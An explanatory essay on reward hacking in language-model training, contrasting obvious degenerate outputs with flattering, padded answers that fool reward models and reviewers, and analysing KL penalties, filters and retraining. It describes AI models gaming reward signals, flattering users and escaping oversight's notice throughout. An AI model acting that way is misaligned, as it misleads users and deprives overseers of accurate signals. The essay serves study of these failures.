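# Why human-plausible reward hacking is harder to catch than degenerate outputs

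## What reward hacking is, and the two forms it takes in text

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system scores well on the signal that trains or grades it without doing what its designers meant that signal to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), cite a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. In language models, the signal is usually a score for a piece of text, and reward hacking takes two distinct forms. Lambert gives an example of each in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback. One is long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. The other is repetition of rare tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that happens to raise the score.

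The repeated tokens are a *degenerate output*, text that any reader can see is broken. The long, confident answer is a *human-plausible exploit*, text that gains reward through a flaw in the reward signal but reads like a normal good answer.

### How human feedback becomes a reward

The standard setting for both forms is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI started with a language model that had learned only to continue text. Contractors wrote sample answers to a range of prompts, and the developers trained the model to imitate those answers. The resulting model later served as the *reference model*, the standard of normal text.

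Next, the model writes four to nine answers to a prompt, and a labeler ranks them. Each ranking gives a preference for every pair of answers, so nine answers yield 36 comparisons. The developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these preferences. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single score. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one, which is about 73% for a difference of 1 and about 88% for a difference of 2. The labels are noisy. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings weren't used in training about 70% of the time.

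The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. This step needs no human labels, so the policy can produce a great many answers that no person reads. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that achieves

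$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The expected reward on the left pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, deservedly or not. The term on the right is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become than it was under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would seldom have written. The number β sets the price of that movement. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets training carry it far away.

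*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid and to encourage coherent text. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit *overoptimization*, which is training past the point where a higher reward corresponds to better answers.

In *Lecture 10* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists recent training recipes for AI agents that omit the KL penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Much of the reward in such training comes from checks on a final answer or a piece of code, which Lambert considers much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. When a program cannot check the answer, developers often ask another language model to judge it, which brings back many of the weaknesses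 of reward models.

### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. If J_proxy is the expected reward under the proxy, which training uses, and J_true is the expected reward under the true reward function, the pair is hackable when there are policies π and π′ with J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

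Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner cares equally about all three. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the reward still omits the kitchen, but it never ranks one set of rooms above another when the owner ranks them the other way. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, at least while the robot picks from a fixed list of plans. Once the options include every policy that acts partly at random, as language models do, they prove that a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike.

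For practical purposes, then, some reversal exists for any reward model. The theorem doesn't show whether training will reach it or what the resulting text would look like. Lambert points out that reward hacking is also different from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same test, whereas a model that hacks its reward can do well on them because the test itself was imperfect from the start.

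### One question, two bad answers

Suppose a user writes, "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. It's fine if I reheat it properly, right?" The right answer is no. Some bacteria form spores that survive cooking, and at room temperature the bacteria can multiply and produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Both invented answers below could score higher than a short, correct "no".

| | Degenerate | Human-plausible |
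|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Thought process: safe safe rice certainly certainly :: steps steps steps certainly" | "Great question, and your instinct is right: heat is what makes leftovers safe. 1. Add a splash of water. 2. Heat the rice until it steams all the way through, which kills bacteria. 3. Serve at once. With these simple precautions your rice will be both delicious and safe." |
| Source of the reward | An accident in how the reward model scores strings unlike its training data | Agreement with the user, a numbered list, extra length and a confident tone |
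| What a reader notices | The text is broken | Nothing, unless the reader knows about the toxin |

Degenerate answers earn reward for reasons that have little to do with human taste. Labelers rank answers written by a working model, so their rankings include few degenerate answers and do little to keep the scores of such answers low. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, a language model, compared each answer with a reference solution. The policy ended up writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. Answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply, so the failure was obvious from the training curves alone. In later tests, the same judge accepted a single colon as the right answer to about half the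 questions in one dataset. Reward models have this weakness too. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found gibberish that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark scored above answers by GPT-5.

The plausible answer earns its reward from features that often accompany good answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) studied five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest unchanged, then asked reward models, language-model judges and people which version was better. The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choice conflicted with the human majority in about 39%.

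Part of this bias comes from people. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used a list, human annotators had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn this preference into a rule. But the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, compared with only about 15% of the time on lists, and they favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did. So people may mark down some human-plausible exploits when shown a plainer version beside them, and rate others as highly as the reward model does. In these data, only flattery and neat formatting look like clear candidates for the second group.

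Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) judge in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse, and that the models instead learn to look good under evaluation. That may well be right, but a tally of published cases could hardly settle it, because people can only report the exploits they noticed.

### Likely text and convincing text

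In the rice example, the plausible answer is both likely under the reference model and convincing to a person, and the degenerate answer is neither. But text can have one of these properties without the other. Text is *in-distribution* when the reference model would produce it, or something similar, with reasonable probability, and such text may still not convince readers. Lambert quotes a chatbot from 2023 that refused, on ethical grounds, to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Such refusals were common enough to be a standing complaint, and they convinced nobody. A long proof with one well-hidden gap, on the other hand, might fool most readers even though the reference model would almost never have written it. The KL penalty depends on how likely the text is, while a human reviewer responds to how convincing it is, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about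 the other.

How often a judge accepts an answer is a separate property from how likely the model is to produce it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured both. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with language models as judges, and tracked 14 kinds of degenerate answer, such as a lone opening brace. Before training, they estimated how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates *exposure*.

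In the original model, only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 kinds, and control runs from a policy without planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. These runs had no KL penalty, so the rarity of such responses was enough on its own to prevent exploitation for that long. Lyu and colleagues then planted the strings in the policy's fine-tuning data. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of their main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

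A flaw in a judge can thus go unexploited if the policy rarely produces the outputs that trigger it, but the unplanned collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw shows that this isn't guaranteed. The same reasoning suggests that a policy will discover padding and flattery more easily, because ordinary language models already produce plenty of both. This is an extrapolation, since all the patterns in the experiment were degenerate.

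### Three places to catch an exploit

An *automatic filter* flags suspicious text or a suspicious training run without a person reading the answers. It can be a count of repeated words, a threshold on the KL divergence, or a language model with instructions. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), for example, GPT-4o scored answers separately for broken tokens and for templated style. The rice answer with the numbered list contains no broken tokens, and a filter strict enough to flag its style would also flag many good answers.

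A *human reviewer* reads a sample of answers and reports what looks wrong. The reviewer will catch the plausible rice answer only if they know about the toxin or look it up.

*Retraining on fresh labels* can correct an exploit that nobody has recognized. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the process by having labelers compare answers from the current policy and training a new reward model on those comparisons. If the policy has started to write gibberish, labelers will rank it last and the new reward model will score it lower. In practice, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so labelers had less chance to see the outputs it produced. The plausible rice answer poses a worse problem, because a labeler who prefers it to a curt "no, throw it away" adds a comparison in its favor, and retraining then strengthens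 the flaw instead of removing it.

### The larger claim

Reward hacking in chatbots is also part of an older argument about advanced AI, that strong optimization finds flaws in safeguards and overseers miss them. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the part about optimization. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term means that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy U for true values V will "implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V". Selection alone produces this effect, without any malice. Suppose an agent must choose among ten actions by their estimated value. Five are really worth $10 each, with estimates off by about $2, and five are really worth −$20 each, with estimates off by about $100. One of the bad actions will then have the highest estimate roughly nine times in ten. Searching more options makes this worse, and according to Arbital,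 a more powerful AI would find smaller loopholes.

The part about overseers appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The essay argues that human raters make systematic errors, and that a faithfully learned reward will reproduce them. It also argues that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, and that people cannot check all the options a powerful AI searches. *AI safety mindset* recommends thinking like computer security designers, who assume an intelligent opponent is looking for any weakness, though it grants that an AI should not be an opponent if everything goes right.

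Arbital says that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. In the counterexample it gives, the proxy and the true value follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, and picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high true value.

Gibberish that scores well supports only part of the claim that strong optimization finds flaws which overseers miss. It shows that optimization finds flaws, but not that overseers miss them, since anyone who looks can see the gibberish. The plausible kind of reward hacking raises two questions. The first is whether it is really harder to catch with filters, reviewers and retraining. The second is what that would show about the claim. A sceptic can answer that optimization hardly found padding and flattery, since the reference model already wrote that way and labelers already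 liked it. The reply is that the claim predicts exploits that get past overseers, and gibberish does not.

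## What theory says filters and reviewers can detect

The KL term penalizes a policy far less for flattery than for gibberish. Solving the training objective exactly shows how much less, and which exploits remain for filters and reviewers to find.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the policy is a list of probabilities π(y), one for each possible answer y, and the training objective becomes

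$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), so that high-scoring answers gain, and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1 again:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With that expression in place of r(y), the reference probabilities cancel out of the objective and leave

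$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π\* is the only optimal policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof and adds that any other policy falls short of π\* in proportion to its divergence from it.

Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues note that nobody would want this even if the reward were perfect, because the model would always give the same answer.

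Real training moves toward π\* but only approximates it. Under π\*, the odds of one kind of answer against another are their odds under the reference policy, multiplied by e (about 2.7) for each β of reward advantage.

### What flattery and gibberish cost

Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers to a prompt open with flattery, and that the reward model scores those answers higher by some fixed amount. The odds of a flattering opening are 1 to 9. For flattery to reach 80% of answers, the odds must rise to 4 to 1, which is a factor of 36. The natural logarithm of 36 is 3.58, so a reward advantage of 3.58β is enough. The resulting KL divergence is

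$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}\approx 1.4\ \text{nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

A nonsense string, by comparison, might have a reference probability of e⁻⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. A string of only twelve tokens is that improbable if the reference model gives each token a chance of about 1 in 150. The nonsense string would need a reward advantage of about 61β to make up 80% of answers.

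| | Flattering opening | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reference answers | 10% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| Share with a reward advantage of 3.58β | 80% | about 3 in 10²⁵ |
| Reward advantage needed to reach 80% | 3.58β | 61.4β |
| KL divergence at 80% | 1.4 nats | 47.5 nats |

The size of these amounts depends on β. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current fixed value in open-instruct, a public training codebase. At that value, flattery needs a score advantage of 0.18 and the nonsense string needs 3.07. If score differences translate into predicted preferences as they did for InstructGPT, the reward model would have to predict that 54% of labelers would prefer the flattery, or that 96% would prefer the gibberish. A slight bias toward flattery is therefore enough to make it the norm, whereas gibberish requires a gross error. Such errors do occur, as the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers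 shows, so the penalty favours plausible exploits but doesn't rule out degenerate ones.

The same calculation works for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the change in a feature's share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the feature's share under the reference model, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over reference answers with and without it. The factor p(1−p) is 0.09 for the flattering opening and about 10⁻²⁶ for the nonsense string. It is also near zero when the reference model almost always does something, or when it knows a fact so firmly that it almost never agrees with a user who denies it.

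Shapira and colleagues measured whether public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple substitute for training. As the number of samples grew, this produced more agreement on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less on the others. The overall effect of optimization on sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

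When β is small, average scores can be misleading because exp(r/β) rises steeply with r. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh many correcting answers, even if the correcting answers have a higher average score.

### Filters that judge one answer at a time

A filter could flag text that is improbable under the reference model by measuring its average negative log-probability per token. The probability of the whole answer wouldn't work, since any particular long answer is improbable. Suppose the average is about 1 nat per token for ordinary text and 5 for the nonsense string. A threshold of 3 then catches every copy of the string. The flattering opening passes, because the reference model already writes it in one answer out of ten.

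Like the penalty, this filter relies on reference probability. An exploit with reference probability p becomes common only if its reward advantage is around β ln(1/p) or more. If the reward model never overrates an answer by more than 2 points and β is 0.05, the exploits that become common all have a reference probability above roughly e⁻⁴⁰. Doubling β raises that floor to e⁻²⁰. A heavier penalty therefore leaves less gibberish for the filter to catch, and the exploits that survive training look more like ordinary text.

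The alternative is to flag the exploited feature, but this causes false alarms when good answers share it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, and numbered lists appear in 80% of the bad answers and 40% of the good ones. A filter that flags lists will flag 40 bad answers and 380 good ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Suppose instead that 80% of the bad answers contain repeated nonsense tokens, which appear in only one good answer in 10,000. A filter that flags these tokens will also catch 40 bad answers, but it will usually flag no good ones. It raises far fewer false alarms because nonsense tokens are 8,000 times as common in bad answers as in good ones, while lists are only twice as common.

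Real detectors, which researchers have tested on known exploits, combine many signals and can do better than a filter that flags lists. But they still need at least one signal that rarely appears in good answers.

### Counting over many answers

One flattering opening proves very little, but a large rise in how often they appear is easy to see. In twenty answers, the reference model would produce two flattering openings on average, and the trained policy would produce sixteen. The reference model would produce ten or more in about 7 in a million such samples of twenty, and the trained policy would produce fewer than ten in about 6 in 10,000.

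The KL divergence measures the same thing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe it as the expected evidence that the new policy, rather than the reference model, wrote the text. At 1.4 nats per answer, one answer changes the odds by a factor of about 4 on average, and twenty answers change them by a factor of several hundred billion. A single copy of the nonsense string changes them by far more than that.

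Only someone who counts flattering openings will see this evidence. The list of features to count can be long. Even with 1,000 features, each as rare in the reference model as flattery, the chance that any would appear in at least ten of twenty answers by accident is under 1%. The difficulty is having the right feature on the list. In the rice answer, a program can easily check for the compliment, the numbered steps and the length, but it can detect the false claim about heat only if someone has supplied the facts about the toxin. Smaller changes also take more data to detect, with about 300 answers needed to reliably spot a rise from 10% to 15%.

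A count also doesn't show whether a change is bad, since training is supposed to change the model. If the share of answers that ask a clarifying question rises from 10% to 80%, the count and the KL divergence look the same as they would for an equal rise in flattery. Someone still has to judge whether users are better off, and an exploit that pleases people can distort that judgment too.

### Rare nonsense and heavy-tailed rewards

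The arithmetic so far suggests that a policy with a low average KL divergence must write normal-looking text. It need not. If the policy uses the nonsense string once in 1,000 answers, the divergence is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{e^{-60}}+0.999\ln 0.999\approx 0.05\ \text{nats}$$

which is less than a twentieth of the cost of the flattery. This could happen if the reward model badly overrates the string on one prompt in 1,000 and scores it sensibly on the rest. A chart of average KL would barely move. A reviewer who reads 100 random answers has about a 10% chance of meeting the string, although anyone who meets it will recognize it. A filter that checks every answer would catch it, so automatic checks have a clear advantage over human sampling for this kind of failure.

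How much reward a policy can gain from such rare outputs depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes this relationship when the reward U is the true value V plus an error X. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with stock market returns. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

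Suppose the reward has a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³. If a policy imitates the reference model 99% of the time and produces outputs with a reward above 1,000 the other 1%, its average reward rises by at least 10 and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces outputs with a reward above a million in 1 answer out of 100,000, its average reward rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail that falls as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is about 10 nats in both cases, so using rarer, more extreme outputs doesn't reduce it.

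Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies reach any reward level at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, the answers from these policies are on average no better than the reference model's. If instead the reward's error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy reaches any level of true value as the KL penalty weakens. The heavy-tailed theorem doesn't show that training will find the bad policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also note that a reward with an upper limit removes the problem.

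They examined two public reward models, one small and one with 7 billion parameters. Scores for random token sequences and for answers by a Llama chat model looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched for strings that the larger model would score highest. The best one they found scored about 2.2, against 0.3 for ordinary answers, but its reference probability was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. By the formula for π\*, the string would become common only if β were below about 0.0014. A stronger search might find higher-scoring strings, and later reward models may behave differently, but for these two the penalty looks adequate against gibberish.

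That result is less reassuring about plausible exploits, because it leaves open whether errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are, since other experiments have measured real quality falling as training pushes the reward up, and light-tailed, independent errors would not produce that fall. Kwa and colleagues also describe a reward that is correct on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. Under strong optimization, the highest scores then all go to middling answers, because middling answers with errors in their favor are more common than excellent answers. A reward model that overrates polished but mediocre answers would have this structure, and none of its errors would need to be extreme.

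### A reference model that only imitates people

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, which is an imitation of human writers. Cohen and colleagues argue that relying on an imitation weakens the protection. If a trusted person would never take some action but the imitation gives it a small probability, the policy can take that action as often as the imitation does without incurring any KL penalty. The same policy's KL divergence from the person would be infinite.

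They argue that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation cannot be sure what the person would do, so it leaves some probability on actions the person would never take, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. They add that policies earning nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, meaning that a short computer program could carry them out, and that an imitator that prefers simple explanations will be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

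They prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, there is a policy with nearly maximal reward whose total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fairly small bound. The bound depends on how long a description of the reward and the event must be, not on how well the imitated people behaved. More training data strengthens the protection only extremely slowly.

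In their experiment, the language model Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained only the teacher, rewarding it with a sentiment score for the student's replies. A hard limit kept the teacher's KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and these empty turns left room for more of them. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the original Mixtral also gave further empty turns a high probability, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat teacher.

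Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour. Lengthening the conversations under the same limit on total divergence did not reduce the silence, so they advise developers to watch total divergence, since the average per token can be misleadingly small.

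Prolonged silence is an exception to the rule that the KL penalty favours plausible exploits. Any reader would notice it, yet it fits within a modest KL allowance because it is a simple pattern that tends to continue once it starts. The behaviour was bad but not dangerous, and the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-credible model of the person assigns it, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It would also do little against flattery, because the guarantee covers things the imitated people would never do, and people often flatter one another.

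### Training without the penalty

Many recent training recipes omit the KL penalty, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with one. According to Lambert, early systems automatically adjusted the penalty's weight, β, to hold the divergence at a target, and later ones settled on a small fixed value. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Recent methods instead limit how far the model being updated can drift from the copy generating its training samples. This keeps training stable but does not tie the model to its original style.

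With β at zero, the calculation for flattery and nonsense no longer applies. Nothing in the objective favours the plausible exploit, and the best policy is whatever scores highest. Training still tends to reinforce what the model already tries, which is why rare strings went unexploited in the runs by Lyu and colleagues. Lambert also cites research which found that reinforcement learning settles on solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. So ordinary-looking exploits probably keep a weaker advantage, and a filter for improbable text has more exploits to catch.

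### Reviewers who share the raters' errors

No human reviewer would accept a lone colon as a correct answer, but a reviewer with the same tastes, knowledge and time pressure as the raters will tend to share the errors the reward model learned from those raters.

Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10% of answers, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

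$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

If three reviewers each misjudge 10% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote misjudges 2.8%. If all their errors come from the same blind spot, they misjudge the same answers and the rate stays at 10%. If half of each reviewer's errors come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more reviewers with that blind spot can't bring the rate below 5%.

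Training makes a shared blind spot worse. Suppose all three reviewers misjudge flattering answers, which make up 10% of the reference model's answers. If the reward model learned the same blind spot from people like them, training can raise that share to 80%. The reviewers then misjudge 80% of what they read, and their agreement makes the result look more reliable. Independent mistakes don't grow this way because the reward model hasn't learned them, so training doesn't favor answers that cause them.

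Shapira and colleagues show how raters' bias enters the reward. In the ideal case of unlimited data and a reward model that fits raters' choices exactly, the reward favours agreement on a prompt precisely when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one is positive. A few comparisons in which raters reliably catch an error can therefore offset many in which they lean the wrong way. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth they recognize a glaring error and reject the agreeing answer 99% of the time. The log-odds for the first nine add up to 3.6 and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the learned reward favours correction.

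Raters who always miss the error provide no such correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the misconception in question. If they are right, ratings from chatbot users would be a worse source of reward than ratings from separate labelers.

Replacing people with AI reviewers doesn't guarantee independence either. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward based on an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots, and that judges and policies trained in alternation often end up with the same blind spots.

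### Whether fresh labels can repair the reward

In 2023, researchers debated whether retraining on fresh labels is enough to correct a reward model. Adam Gleave and co-authors at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, had argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that nearly all machine learning systems, even very capable ones, have inputs that fool them. Their example was KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, which lost 97% of games to an opponent they had trained to beat it. The opponent's tricks also worked against other Go programs. A reward model is in a worse position than KataGo because training directly rewards the policy for fooling it.

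Gleave and co-authors accepted that human feedback during training can help, but they thought it might fail because the policy could find new exploits faster than people can label them, or could learn to trick the people doing the labeling.

The first commenter to reply disputed the need for robust reward models. Each time the policy found an exploit, people could correct the reward model with fresh labels, repeating the cycle as often as necessary. The reward model would only have to be right about text that the current policy is likely to write. On this view, a fragile reward model requires more labels but does not make the method fail, and the commenter expected larger models to need fewer labels. The method works only if people are hard for the AI to fool.

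The other side of the exchange agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but questioned how many it would take. If each correction generalizes to similar exploits, the work is manageable. If people must label most exploits individually, the work could grow exponentially. Training other models on attacks had made them sturdier but still left them vulnerable. The first commenter answered that RLHF was a commercial success and that labeling costs did not seem to be a serious obstacle.

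For gibberish, which labelers will almost always reject, the optimistic side has the stronger argument, and the remaining uncertainty is about cost. But the argument depends on labelers rejecting the bad output, and they don't reliably reject plausible exploits. Suppose labelers prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 60% of the time. However many labels developers collect, an accurate reward model will score the flattering answer about 0.41 higher. At β = 0.05, that difference is about 8β, which is enough to raise the share of flattering answers from 10% to more than 99%. More labels wouldn't correct this, because the reward model already predicts the labelers' preferences perfectly.

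Gleave and co-authors suggest two measures that could help. The first is to use several different kinds of checks, so that an exploit must get past all of them, though they warn that an exploit that works on one model often works on others. The second is to periodically return the policy to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the newest reward model. The overseer then only has to avoid repeatedly falling for the same exploit, and a large difference between the old and new policies is a sign that the old one was exploiting something. But if labelers like the exploit, both the old and new reward models will reward it, and the two policies will look alike.

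Experiments on repeated labeling can miss this problem because of how they are set up. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates human labels with a reward model much larger than the ones being trained. This can show whether new labels correct the smaller models' mistakes, but not what happens when the labeler is wrong, because the experiment treats the larger model's preferences as the truth.

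## Training experiments that compare a reward model with a better judge

During overoptimization, the reward score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers can't detect this from the score alone, so they also grade the same answers with a judge they trust more than the training reward. This judge, called the *gold standard*, may be a group of people, a larger reward model, a stronger language model or a list of known facts.

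### Summaries that turned into nonsense

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran an influential early experiment of this kind on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on labelers' choices between pairs of summaries, then trained a series of policies against it, each with a different KL penalty and so a different degree of optimization. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by the posts' authors.

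Under light optimization the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. Under heavier optimization the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250. For a post in which a worker complained that a replacement spent all day watching Netflix on the work computer, the policy's summary began, "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and a broken fridge used much the same words, with the same misspellings and plea for help at the end. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

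The labelers caught this failure with their usual side-by-side comparisons, and a single sample is enough to show that something has gone wrong. An automatic filter would have caught it too, because a divergence of 250 nats over a summary of about 50 tokens means the reference model gives the text an average negative log-probability of at least 5 nats per token, well above that of ordinary text.

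The same filter would have been useless on the project's better policies. When labelers compared two summaries from policies trained with human feedback, the summaries' probability under the supervised model predicted the labelers' choices no better than chance, while the reward model still predicted 62% of them.

This line of research also found subtler failures. In OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences, labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers closely and checking their work. Their labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Their reward model was still biased toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, but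 the reward model chose it only 62.6% of the time.

### How quality changes with distance from the reference model

Human labels are too expensive for mapping this rise and fall in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

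They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

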